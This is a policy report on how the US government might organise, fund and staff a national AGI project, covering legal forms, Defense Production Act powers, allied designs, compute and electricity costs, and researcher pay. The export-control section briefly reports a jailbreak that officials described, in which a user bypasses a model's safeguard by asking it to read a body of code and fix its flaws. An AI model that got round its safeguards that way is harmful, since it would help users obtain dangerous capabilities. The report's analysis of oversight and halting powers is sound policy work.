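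By comparison, the developer of OpenAI's data centre campus at Abilene, Texas, announced in 2025 that the site, built for AI, would have about 1.2 gigawatts of power. That is roughly five times the figure for all the department's supercomputers. Electricity is only a rough measure of computing power, since newer chips do more with each watt, but the department's supercomputers include older scientific machines and are unlikely to be more efficient than the Abilene site. Gil has spoken of a gap in the government's AI supercomputing. IFP doubts that the department can close this gap, because companies spend so much more, and suggests that the department might do better to coordinate and to take on risks that companies avoid.

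### Whether Genesis is an AGI project

Genesis has one of Berg and Ho's three features of an AI Manhattan Project, because the government started it. It does not consolidate the developers' chips, since partners contribute some computing time and keep the rest for their own models. Even if the $5 billion were all cash spent in a single year, it would be about 4% of the $122 billion needed to match the Manhattan Project's peak. Genesis is best described as a science programme that uses companies' general models and trains specialised ones of its own. Part of it is military, including a challenge to design nuclear weapon components with AI agents.

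Gil's argument for the mission complicates that description. He told Congress that an adversary that changed its research methods first would be "1,000x better" rather than 10% better, and that "we just have to act like our lives depend on it". Advocates of an AGI race make much the same argument, and officials who accept it for scientific AI may find it hard to reject for AGI.

The other is a small programme on self-improving AI. The $150 million from the 2025 law was for steps towards self-improving models for science and engineering, and the models consortium has a team on the subject, according to Department of Energy slides. The law directed most of the effort to cleaning data, and a model that gets better at predicting the properties of alloys is far from AGI. Still, self-improvement techniques might also work in more general models, so this programme deserves closer safety review than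 its budget suggests.

Genesis could save a later AGI project some time. The department already has secure sites, working relationships with the main developers and experience running large computers. The order also requires it to develop model-sharing agreements and procedures for vetting outside users. The department lacks a computer on the scale of the companies' largest, a large staff with experience training frontier models, and any authority to direct the companies. A shift toward an AGI project would probably show in the department's contracts and computer schedules. It might reserve most of a new machine for months to train one general-purpose model, or sign an agreement that gives the government a copy of a developer's model weights.

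## Choosing a legal form and a division of work with companies

The legal form of a national AGI project largely determines who owns the model weights, who loses money if the work fails and who can order a halt. A halt can mean withdrawing a model from its users or stopping a training run, and an official who can order one may not be able to order the other. The table shows the usual arrangements under seven legal forms. A contract can change most of these arrangements, so a bill should specify them.

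| Form and precedent | Owner of the weights | Who bears losses | Who can order a halt | Law needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor-run government laboratory (Los Alamos) | The government, if the contract provides for it | Taxpayers | The agency or the laboratory's director | Funding; existing law probably covers the rest |
| Multiyear purchase contracts | The company | The company, apart from cancellation charges | The company | Authority to commit future years' money |
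| Milestone payments (NASA cargo) | The company | Both; the government loses only what it has paid | The company | Funding and flexible contracting powers, which NASA and the Pentagon have |
| Consortium with matching funds (SEMATECH) | The consortium or its members | The government and the members | The consortium's board | Funding and some antitrust protection |
| Federal land and power for private data centres | The company | The company | The company, unless the lease provides otherwise | Mostly existing leasing and permitting law |
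| State shareholding (Intel) | The company | All shareholders, including taxpayers | Managers, unless the state holds a veto | Authority to buy shares |
| Allied company (Intelsat) | The joint company | Member governments and investors | Members, by vote | A treaty and an act of Congress |

### How the forms work

The government owns Los Alamos, but a contractor employs most of the people who work there. The University of California ran the laboratory from 1943, and a group that includes the university runs it now. The government pays approved costs plus a fee, so the contractor can pay higher salaries than the civil service and risks little of its own money. Work is easy to halt. In 2004 the director suspended almost all of it because two classified computer disks seemed to be missing. Parts of the laboratory stayed idle for months, and investigators later concluded that the disks had never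 existed.

An AGI laboratory of this kind would start well behind the companies unless a frontier developer ran it. That developer would probably also be selling its own models, and would want to keep its best methods out of a laboratory whose results the government owned. Buying the leading developers outright would avoid this conflict of interest but cost trillions of dollars, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024).

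Under a multiyear purchase contract, the commission's main request in 2024, the company trains the model, keeps the weights and sells access. The government can refuse to buy a model it considers unsafe, but can't stop the company from training the model or selling it to others.

NASA's commercial cargo programme paid companies fixed sums for completing agreed steps, such as a design review, a round of fundraising or a test flight. NASA chose SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler in 2006. Kistler failed to raise the private money it had promised, so NASA ended the agreement the next year, after paying about $32 million of a possible $207 million. Orbital Sciences took its place. SpaceX and Orbital both later delivered cargo to the space station, and the companies paid more than half of the development costs. Milestone payments suit spacecraft because it is easy to check whether one has docked. They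 would suit parts of an AGI project, such as a data centre that has to pass a security test, better than AGI itself. They would also give the government less influence than NASA had, because frontier developers can raise far more money elsewhere.

Fourteen American chipmakers founded SEMATECH in 1987 to catch up with Japan. The Defense Department paid about $100 million a year, and the members matched it. The members planned to develop manufacturing methods together, but they were reluctant to show rivals their best processes, so the consortium turned to helping their equipment suppliers. AI developers would probably be reluctant too. They might share safety tests and defences against theft, but they are unlikely to share their training methods. The Genesis Mission's consortium requires even less of its members than SEMATECH did.

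Leasing federal land to a company is the lightest form. The company gets a site and a faster grid connection, and the government gets rent and any conditions it writes into the lease. These could include security standards, inspections and a right to cut the power, but the government has to ask for them before it signs, while the company still needs the site.

Shares give a government less control than people tend to assume. When the US government took about 10% of Intel in August 2025, it accepted no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. That year it also obtained a "golden share" in US Steel, which lets the president veto certain decisions, such as closing plants. For an AGI project, a golden share with a veto over large training runs and transfers of model weights would be more useful to the government than a 10% stake. Ordinary shares also give the government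 a financial reason to keep a profitable but dangerous model on sale.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act could strengthen any of these forms. Neenan and Nicastro (2023), in *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, describe its three active parts. Title I covers priorities and allocations. Title III lets the government lend money, promise to buy, and install equipment in private plants. Title VII includes powers to gather information and to arrange voluntary agreements between companies.

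The Pentagon routinely uses the Defense Production Act's priority power, which puts government orders first. It places about 300,000 such orders a year, according to *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, an article from Marine Corps University. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) argued that a president could already use the act to buy AI chips ahead of other customers and build a public computing service.

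The allocation power is broader. It lets the president distribute materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks the national defence requires. During the Korean War the government used it to ration copper and aluminium between military and civilian factories. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that presidents have barely used it since, so courts have had few chances to define its limits.

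No court has decided whether a president could use the Defense Production Act's allocation power to pool the developers' chips without Congress. The argument for this is that the act lets the president allocate facilities and services, and a data centre is a facility and computing time is a service. The argument against it is that in 1950 Congress included a separate power to requisition property, which it would not have needed if allocation allowed the president to take property. Congress let that separate power lapse in 1953. In 1952 the Supreme Court also ruled that President Truman could not seize the steel mills without authority from Congress. Today's court is sceptical when officials find vast powers in ambiguous statutes, and it recently struck down most of Trump's emergency tariffs.

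The strength of the government's claim probably depends on which part of the pool it wants. It has a strong claim to new chips, because Nvidia already sells them and the government would only be moving to the front of the queue, and a fair claim to computing time from a company that rents out its data centres. A developer that uses all its chips itself could object that it doesn't sell computing time, since companies may reject priority orders for a service they don't perform unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The same objection applies to weights, because the leading developers mostly sell access to their best models and keep the files. The act excludes employment contracts from the priority power, so officials could not use that power to conscript researchers.

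Title VII of the Defense Production Act also lets companies make voluntary agreements with protection from antitrust law, and Congress has made that protection permanent. Developers willing to share chips might therefore not need a new law. If they are unwilling, a sponsor who wants to pool chips should ask Congress for a new law, because a project that depends on the act's allocation power could spend its first year in court. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, supports using the act for AI but suggests that allocation might be better kept for emergencies.

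The act also expires regularly. Congress had extended it only to 30 September 2026, according to Rozenshtein. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million in Title III money eight days after that date, so the administration was still relying on at least that part. Neenan and Nicastro counted 53 renewals by 2023 and one gap of about ten months, which Congress closed by backdating the law. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that a House committee voted 41–0 in April 2026 for a bill that would, among other things, limit the use of the act to buy shares in companies. A ten-year AGI project would be safer with its powers written into its own statute.

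### Two designs that include allies

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and the main companies train frontier models together. The table shows how he ranks this partnership, a private project and a purely national one on seven criteria.

| Criterion | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Allied | National | Private |
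| Secure | National | Allied | Private |
| Safe | Allied | National | Private |
| Non-adversarial | Allied | Private | National |
| Peaceful | Allied | Private | National |
| Hard to misuse | Allied | Private | National |
| Feasible | Private | National | Allied |

The ranks are Belfield's judgements and don't show how far apart the options are. "Non-adversarial" means free of a harmful race, and "peaceful" means unlikely to provoke a conflict. These overlap, so the allied option gets credit twice for much the same advantage.

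The partnership would begin with a pilot, in which members would build one cluster in the United States, with American agencies in charge of security, and train one model. Other buyers would have taken the current generation of chips by the time governments agreed on the pilot, so members would commit in advance to buying the next generation, much as Operation Warp Speed did with vaccines. Members could use the model through a central service, or licensed bodies in each country could hold copies of the weights. If the pilot went well, the partnership would invest in larger clusters and gradually absorb private developers. Chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to it, but governments would not ban rival projects.

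Belfield ranks his own proposal last for feasibility, but its more serious weakness is that the allies have little say. He expects the US government to make the final decisions after consulting the others, whose main protection is that they can leave. But a country that withdrew would leave behind any cluster it had helped to pay for on American soil. The partnership could therefore become a national project with foreign funding, without the advantages he claims for it.

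*An international project to develop AGI* sets out the philosopher William MacAskill's design, which would give the allies votes. It is part of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series*, published in January 2026. He models the project on Intelsat, which governments set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. An American company, Comsat, managed the system and at first held about 61% of it.

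MacAskill's version has nine founding countries: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and four that matter to the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The organisation would hire one or more companies to build AGI and would own the resulting models. Members would need its approval to train any model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP. Half of its compute would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and any founder's leaders could use switches to shut the data centres down. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights.

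The United States would have 52% of the shares, the other founders 15% together, and countries in good standing 10%. Later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or which company to hire, would need two thirds. The United States and all eight other founders would together have 67%, barely enough to pass one.

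Under the draft treaty, however, companies may buy shares but get no votes. If they bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could make major decisions alone as well. In MacAskill's summary of the plan, major decisions also need the agreement of two thirds of the founders, which would prevent this. The draft treaty omits that condition, and anyone who borrows the text should add it.

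The design's main weakness is that it would be hard to enforce against its strongest member, the United States. Splitting the encrypted weights protects them in storage, but a data centre has to assemble them to run the model, and half of the data centres would be in the United States. MacAskill concedes that the country might refuse to let foreign leaders switch off its machines. He suggests that each founder could instead own a share of the chips and be able to destroy only that share. He has also become more hesitant about international projects, partly because he now gives more weight to the possibility that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment.

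### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A contract dispute in 2026 shows how the US government and an AI company can behave when they disagree. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 27 February to agree. The Associated Press reported that defence officials warned they might otherwise invoke the Defense Production Act or label the company a supply-chain risk.

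Rozenshtein distinguishes two demands the government could have made under the act. The first is for the existing model without the contract's restrictions. The government could call that the same product on new terms, while Anthropic could call it a product that it sells to nobody. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power somewhat favours the government here. The second demand is for Anthropic to retrain Claude without its built-in safeguards. This looks much more like ordering a new product, and might also violate the company's freedom of speech. He adds that the government's two threats are hard to reconcile, since it would be treating Anthropic's technology as essential to defence in one and the company as a danger to defence in the other.

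The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal court in California ruled in August that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

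The government could risk this fight because it had other suppliers, including the eight companies whose systems it agreed in May to put on classified networks. In a single national project, it would find it harder to break with the only developer, and that developer would find it harder to refuse its demands. In both cases, limits on use that exist only in a contract are weak protection, because a later defence secretary can demand new terms. Congress could make those limits harder to remove by writing them into law.

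The White House has since told agencies to ensure that companies cannot, without approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that troops depend on. Otherwise, a supplier could switch off a system in the middle of an operation. But under this rule, a developer that discovered a dangerous fault might have to wait for permission to fix it. A national project's contracts would need an emergency procedure that specifies who decides and how quickly.

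### The June export controls

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June covers early access to frontier models. Developers who take part also let the government help choose which trusted partners get a model early. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Just Security argued that the president could not have imposed licensing anyway unless an existing or new statute authorized it.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used an existing statute to issue Anthropic an export-control directive to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone that evening. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls to regulate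 a specific frontier model for national security.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had described a jailbreak only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, a user could bypass a safeguard by asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company argued that other public models could do the same, but it had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and officials may have known things they could not put in a letter. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

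Other developers adjusted quickly. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, but said such a process should not become "the long-term default" (RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026)). It got permission for a general release in early July. The administration reportedly finished its rules for early access in August but had not published them by 13 October (Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026)).

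The United States can therefore get a model withdrawn within hours without owning anything. But the directive concerned who could use the models, and did not order Anthropic to stop training new ones. It also had no published standard that the company could meet or challenge. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which is highly critical of the president, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It proposes that Congress create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases, if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process. A sponsor could reasonably start drafting from these two proposals, since one comes from a think tank hostile to the administration and the other from a company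 that has been subject to the power.

### Signs of a failing partnership

Capture by suppliers means that the government comes to depend on the companies it is supposed to supervise. It often starts when the government neglects to buy something it will need later. For example, the Pentagon did not obtain all the technical data it needed to maintain the F-35 fighter independently, and has relied heavily on the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, ever since. In an AGI project, auditors should worry if officials cannot run or test the model without the developer's staff, if the developer writes its own acceptance tests, or if only one company bids for the next stage.

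An inspector could easily check for unclear command by asking the agency, the company and the data centre's operator who has the authority to stop a training run that night. If they name different people, nobody is reliably in charge. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* described the administration's approach as case-by-case interventions without clear rules, under which a company can follow one agency's published policy and still be surprised by another agency's order.

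Cost-plus drift happens when a fixed-price contract slowly becomes one in which the government pays whatever the work costs. Each concession can look sensible at the time. For example, NASA agreed to pay Boeing about $287 million above its fixed prices to avoid a gap in flights to the space station, and the agency's inspector general later judged much of the payment unnecessary. Congress could watch for this drift by requiring an annual report of the share of payments that depended on passing an independent test. If that share falls while the deadlines move back, the companies no longer carry the risk the contract assigned to them.

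## Estimating the cost, computing power and electricity

The commission's 2024 recommendation gave no cost estimate, so a sponsor has to work one out. Most people start from what the Manhattan Project and Apollo cost, which can produce estimates from about $33 billion in total to $244 billion a year.

### What the precedents cost

The historical figures in the table come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The row for 2026 dollars increases the 2008-dollar figures by half, because prices have risen by roughly that much since 2008.

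| | Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | Apollo, 1960–73 |
|---|---|---|
| Total in money of the day | $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion |
| Total in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion |
| Total in 2026 dollars | About $33 billion | About $147 billion |
| Share of GDP in the peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Share of federal spending in the peak year | 1.0% | 2.2% |

Adjusting the Manhattan Project's cost for inflation gives a much smaller sum than matching its share of GDP. Berg and Ho's figure of $122 billion, or 0.4% of the 2025 economy, covers a single year but is more than three times the inflation-adjusted cost of the whole project. The American economy was far smaller in the 1940s, so the same inflation-adjusted spending took a larger share of it. A bill that promises "Manhattan Project funding" should specify which conversion it uses.

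Sources also disagree about Apollo's peak spending. Chessen and Martell, like the Congressional Research Service, put both projects near 0.4% of GDP, while Berg and Ho put Apollo's peak at 0.8% because they count all of NASA. The Congressional Research Service reports that NASA received $4.5 billion in fiscal 1966, about 0.6% of GDP, of which $3.0 billion went to Apollo. The 0.8% figure matches NASA's total spending that year, about $5.9 billion, so the $4.5 billion probably leaves out some of the agency's costs. Matching Apollo's peak share of GDP, rather than NASA's, would take roughly half of the $244 billion.

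The federal government now spends about $7 trillion a year, so $244 billion would be around 3.5% of its budget, a larger share than either precedent.

### Epoch AI's calculation

In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated how large a training run the government could buy with $244 billion a year for three years. The table follows their arithmetic.

| Step | Figure | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the money that buys hardware | 80% of $244 billion | $195 billion a year |
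| Three years of buying, with chips improving 30% a year | 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 | $779 billion at first-year prices |
| Computing speed per dollar | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP a second | 1.7 × 10²² FLOP a second |
| Length of the run | 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds | 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Share of top speed that chips reach in practice | 40% | 5.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Gain from less precise arithmetic | × 2 | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

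The speed per dollar is for Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022, and implies a price of about $45,000 per chip, including its share of the server. The doubling in the last row comes from using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which lets the chip do about twice as many operations per second. The result is nearly 6,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4.

Berg and Ho made a second estimate by counting chips. They valued the AI hardware already in the United States at $99 billion and projected that Nvidia's American customers would buy about $230 billion more each year. By their calculation, a single project with all of this hardware would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s by the end of 2027. They estimated that these chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a 100-day run. With the table's 40% and 8-bit assumptions, the same run comes to about 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, close to their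 headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹.

They estimated that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, compared with New York City's average of 5.7. Their estimate is probably too low. They assumed 40% utilisation, and the total seems to work only if they applied that figure to electricity as well as to computing. But a chip that is waiting for data still draws a good deal of power. Without reducing the electricity for utilisation, the total is about 18 gigawatts.

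Both estimates assume ample money, political support and suppliers that can deliver. Berg and Ho raised several doubts themselves. A war over Taiwan might persuade Congress to start a national project, but it would also cut off the supply of chips. Such a large order could push up prices, an effect they did not model. Developers also need time to run experiments before a big training run. GPT-4.5, for example, took longer and needed more human effort than OpenAI expected.

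### Private spending in 2026

The largest change since Berg and Ho wrote is in corporate spending. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the 2026 capital spending forecasts of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft and gets $720–740 billion, about the same as three years of the Apollo-sized budget ($732 billion). Fitzgerald thinks the four companies are likely to spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

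This total overstates American investment in AI because it includes data centres abroad and some spending on things other than AI. Amazon's $220 billion, for instance, includes spending on robots and satellites, as D'Innocenzio (2026) notes in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*.

*The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) uses a narrower measure and estimates that AI data centres, chips and networking accounted for about 0.8% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI calculates this share by adding data centre construction, an estimate for networking equipment, and company spending on computers above the 2015–2022 trend. The method may count some ordinary office computers as AI.

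Private investment had therefore reached NASA's peak share of GDP by early 2026. The four companies' spending rose by more than half between the first quarter and the third. If AI investment within the United States grew at the same pace, it is now about 1.3% of GDP.

### Rerunning the calculation

Chips' performance per dollar has also grown faster than the 30% a year that Berg and Ho assumed. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that it has grown 49% a year since 2023. It was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

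Suppose Congress provides the same $244 billion a year from 2027 to 2029. Two more years of progress at 49% a year would raise the starting performance per dollar from 2.2 × 10¹⁰ to 4.9 × 10¹⁰ FLOP a second. If the improvement continues and the other assumptions stay the same, the project could buy the equivalent of about 45 million H100s, and a 100-day run at the end of 2029 would use 3.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP. This estimate is slightly too high because Epoch AI's trend is adjusted for inflation and the budget is not.

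The next table compares this run with what existing and planned hardware could do in 100 days. The site sizes come from Epoch AI, which uses satellite images and permits to track data centres.

| Hardware | H100-equivalents | 100-day training run |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest known site | 1.5 million | 1.0 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Meta's Hyperion site, planned for January 2028 | 3.7 million | 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
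| Five leading developers pooled, December 2025 | 6.1 million | 4.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Berg and Ho's chip count for the end of 2027 | 27 million | 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| $244 billion a year, 2027–2029 | 45 million | 3.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

According to Epoch AI, the largest training run with a published estimate is still Grok 4's, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Some of the newest models probably used more, but developers disclose little about them.

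Whether the project would get ahead of the companies depends on how fast their training runs continue to grow. The compute used in frontier training runs has risen fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend continued from Grok 4, it would reach 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in mid-2029, before the project had finished buying its chips. The trend may already be slowing, because it implies a run of about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by now, and no published estimate confirms one. Epoch AI also attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs, which developers can't keep lengthening forever. Even so, a sponsor can no longer assume that an Apollo-sized budget would put a national project about two years ahead, as seemed likely in 2025.

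### What pooling would add

Pooling requires only control over existing chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's Superintelligence Labs 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The uncertainty is large, and Google DeepMind may have been using more than OpenAI. These five frontier developers together had about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone, a little below Berg and Ho's figure of four to five times.

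If the five increased their computing power 2.5-fold in 2026, in line with chip sales, they now have about 15 million H100-equivalents. A 100-day run on all of them would use about 10²⁹ FLOP, close to Berg and Ho's original estimate, and the government would not have to buy any chips.

But many of these chips are already in use. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving its customers, so a project that took everything would have to switch off ChatGPT and its rivals for three months. Taking only the half used for research would give about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP and stop the developers' own research. The chips are also of several designs and spread across dozens of sites. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud companies, so a law to pool the chips would also have to cover those companies, whether they consented or were compelled.

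### What public money would add

Spending $244 billion a year would make the government a buyer about the size of Amazon. Because chips are scarce, much of that money would raise prices or, if the government used priority orders, divert hardware from other buyers. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, and that its finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that data centre construction is already displacing home building.

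Public money would matter more if private money ran out. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell 70% to $62 billion in the year to September. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after its October results. If lenders and shareholders cut their funding, a government could keep construction going and would probably pay less for its chips. There is no sign yet that they have. A case study of Anthropic, listed on Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. A sponsor could draft an Apollo-sized budget as a reserve that Congress releases if private investment falls below a stated level.

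The government could do other useful things for much less money. It can offer federal land, speed up permits and coordinate grid connections, which takes mostly staff time. It can pay for protection against theft by foreign spies, which companies tend to underfund because they would bear only part of the loss. It can also fund research with no obvious customer, including much alignment work. None of these requires the government to own a training run, and listing them separately in the budget would let Congress fund them even if it rejects the rest.

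### Electricity and construction

OpenAI has disclosed that its computing drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. At OpenAI's ratio of power to computing speed, 45 million H100-equivalents would need nearly 50 gigawatts. If chips become 40% more efficient each year, as Berg and Ho assume, the project would need about 17 gigawatts, three times New York City's average electricity demand.

Supplying 17 gigawatts to one site would be harder than paying for it. At eight cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $12 billion a year, or 5% of the budget. But the largest sites today are only approaching one gigawatt. The capacity of the largest site has doubled about every ten months, and at that pace it would reach 17 gigawatts in 2030. An earlier training run would probably have to be spread over several sites, and engineers would then have to move enormous amounts of data between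 them without leaving chips idle.

Berg and Ho are more optimistic. They note that companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, none of it planned as of 2021, and that the government could requisition power from existing plants near a site. Enough new gas plants for their 7.4-gigawatt project would cost only about $8 billion, which leaves room to pay extra for speed. However, they also report that power plants above three gigawatts have historically taken around five years to build, and customers are already waiting for the planned gas capacity.

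Developers can build a gigawatt data centre in about two years, according to Epoch AI. The estimate starts at the first visible land clearing, so it excludes any earlier time spent finding a site, getting permits and arranging a grid connection. Some developers avoid waiting for the grid by generating their own power. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* reports that xAI ran its first Colossus site on mobile generators because the local grid could not supply enough electricity. A government project could do the same, though neighbours who object to the noise and fumes could take it to court.

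### Chips and experiments

Most advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan. Trade figures understate this dependence, because American data centres import many of their computers from Mexico. Apricitas, an economics newsletter, points out that those machines mostly contain Taiwanese chips. New factories take years to build, so a project that starts in 2027 would depend on Taiwan for nearly all its AI chips.

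High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, is also an increasingly binding constraint, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make most of it. Congress can't order South Korean factories to serve Americans first, so the project would need either long-term contracts or an agreement with the South Korean government.

Even with every chip delivered, the project could not start its largest training run immediately. Researchers test new methods on small models, then on larger ones, because a method that works at one size can fail at the next. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said in a podcast quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that developers want to be sure of their methods before they commit to a long and expensive run. The article cites Grok 4 as a warning, because xAI pretrained it on more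 data than any other model at the time, yet it was not markedly better than smaller rivals. Some people suspect that xAI lacked the improved methods used to train those smaller models.

These experiments use a lot of compute as well as time. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. The $244 billion calculation does not account for this. If the project devoted half its chips to experiments throughout, its largest 100-day run would fall to about 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

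### How Congress would pay

The multiyear contracts that the commission wanted are hard to sign under annual budgets, because officials generally may not commit money that Congress has not provided. Private buyers have no such limit, and Google had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026. To make similar commitments, the project would need all $732 billion at the start or a law that lets it commit later years' money. Congress often misses its October budget deadline and passes a stopgap, which usually continues the previous year's funding and prevents agencies from starting new programmes. If the project were due to double its chip orders that autumn, a stopgap would delay the increase.

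The Manhattan Project avoided this through secrecy and war. Its first estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, but it cost $2.2 billion over a longer period. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department what the Congressional Research Service calls essentially a "blank check". This would be hard to repeat at $244 billion a year, since the whole US intelligence budget is a little over $100 billion.

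Congress funded Apollo openly, and the funding peaked in 1966, three years before the landing, then fell quickly. An AGI project could not count on a similar fall in costs. If chips last four years, as Berg and Ho assume, replacing the hardware from the three-year programme would cost almost $150 billion a year.

A program with a smaller annual budget can still cost more in total. Federal research on energy technology never took more than 0.1% of GDP in a year, but over 35 years it cost $118 billion in 2008 dollars, more than the Apollo program.

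### Signs of an unrealistic budget

Several of these problems show up in the budget document itself, before Congress has spent anything:

- The document gives one large number without saying whether it is annual or total, or whether it comes from inflation or from a share of GDP.
- It counts money that companies would spend anyway as part of the project.
- The sponsor prices millions of chips at today's rate and has no delivery dates from the manufacturers of the chips and memory.
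- The data centre is due to open less than two years after the bill passes, and no utility has agreed in writing to supply it.
- Nearly all the compute is for one final training run, with little for experiments.
- The contracts run for five years and the appropriation for one.
- Spending stops when the model is finished, with nothing for electricity, security, replacement chips or the cost of closing the project early.

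## Recruiting and keeping researchers

A national AGI project would need people who know how to train a frontier model, and nearly all of them work for private companies. The government currently has no power to draft them, so the project would have to attract them, borrow them from their employers, or take over those companies.

### How many people, and where they work

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the data company Zeki counted 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten AI companies in August 2026, an average of about 2,100 per company. Zeki relied on public information, so it may have missed some people.

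Companies used to build frontier models with far fewer people. OpenAI had 375 employees in total in February 2023, according to The Information, and released GPT-4 the next month. Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors* reports that the company planned to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026. A state project could do without many of these employees, since Epoch AI found that nearly a third of the open jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic were related to sales.

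To match one leading developer, a project would need very roughly 2,000 researchers and engineers, perhaps 500 of them senior. It would also need guards, data centre operators and construction workers. Pooling all the developers would bring in many more researchers, but a lot of them do much the same job at rival companies, and some live abroad. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so an American law that pooled Google's chips would not bring the London staff into the project.

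### Pay

Most federal employees are paid on the General Schedule, where salaries can't exceed level IV of a separate scale for senior officials. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) lists that level as $197,200 in *Salary Table No. 2026-EX*. The three highest steps of the top grade all pay $197,200 in the Dallas pay table posted by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST* allows up to $228,000 for senior scientists.

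The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the Commerce Department, competes most directly with the developers for researchers. In December 2025, its parent agency, NIST, advertised a CAISI post with a maximum salary equal to that year's level IV cap.

| Employer or scale | Yearly pay |
|---|---|
| General Schedule, 2026 | Up to $197,200 |
| CAISI post, December 2025 | $120,579 to $195,200 |
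| Senior federal scientists, 2026 | $151,661 to $228,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute, technical posts, 2025 | About £65,000 to £145,000 |
| Contractor-run national laboratory | Set by the contractor; the government reimbursed up to about $650,000 a person in 2024 |
| OpenAI, average employee, 2025 | About $1.5 million in shares, plus salary |

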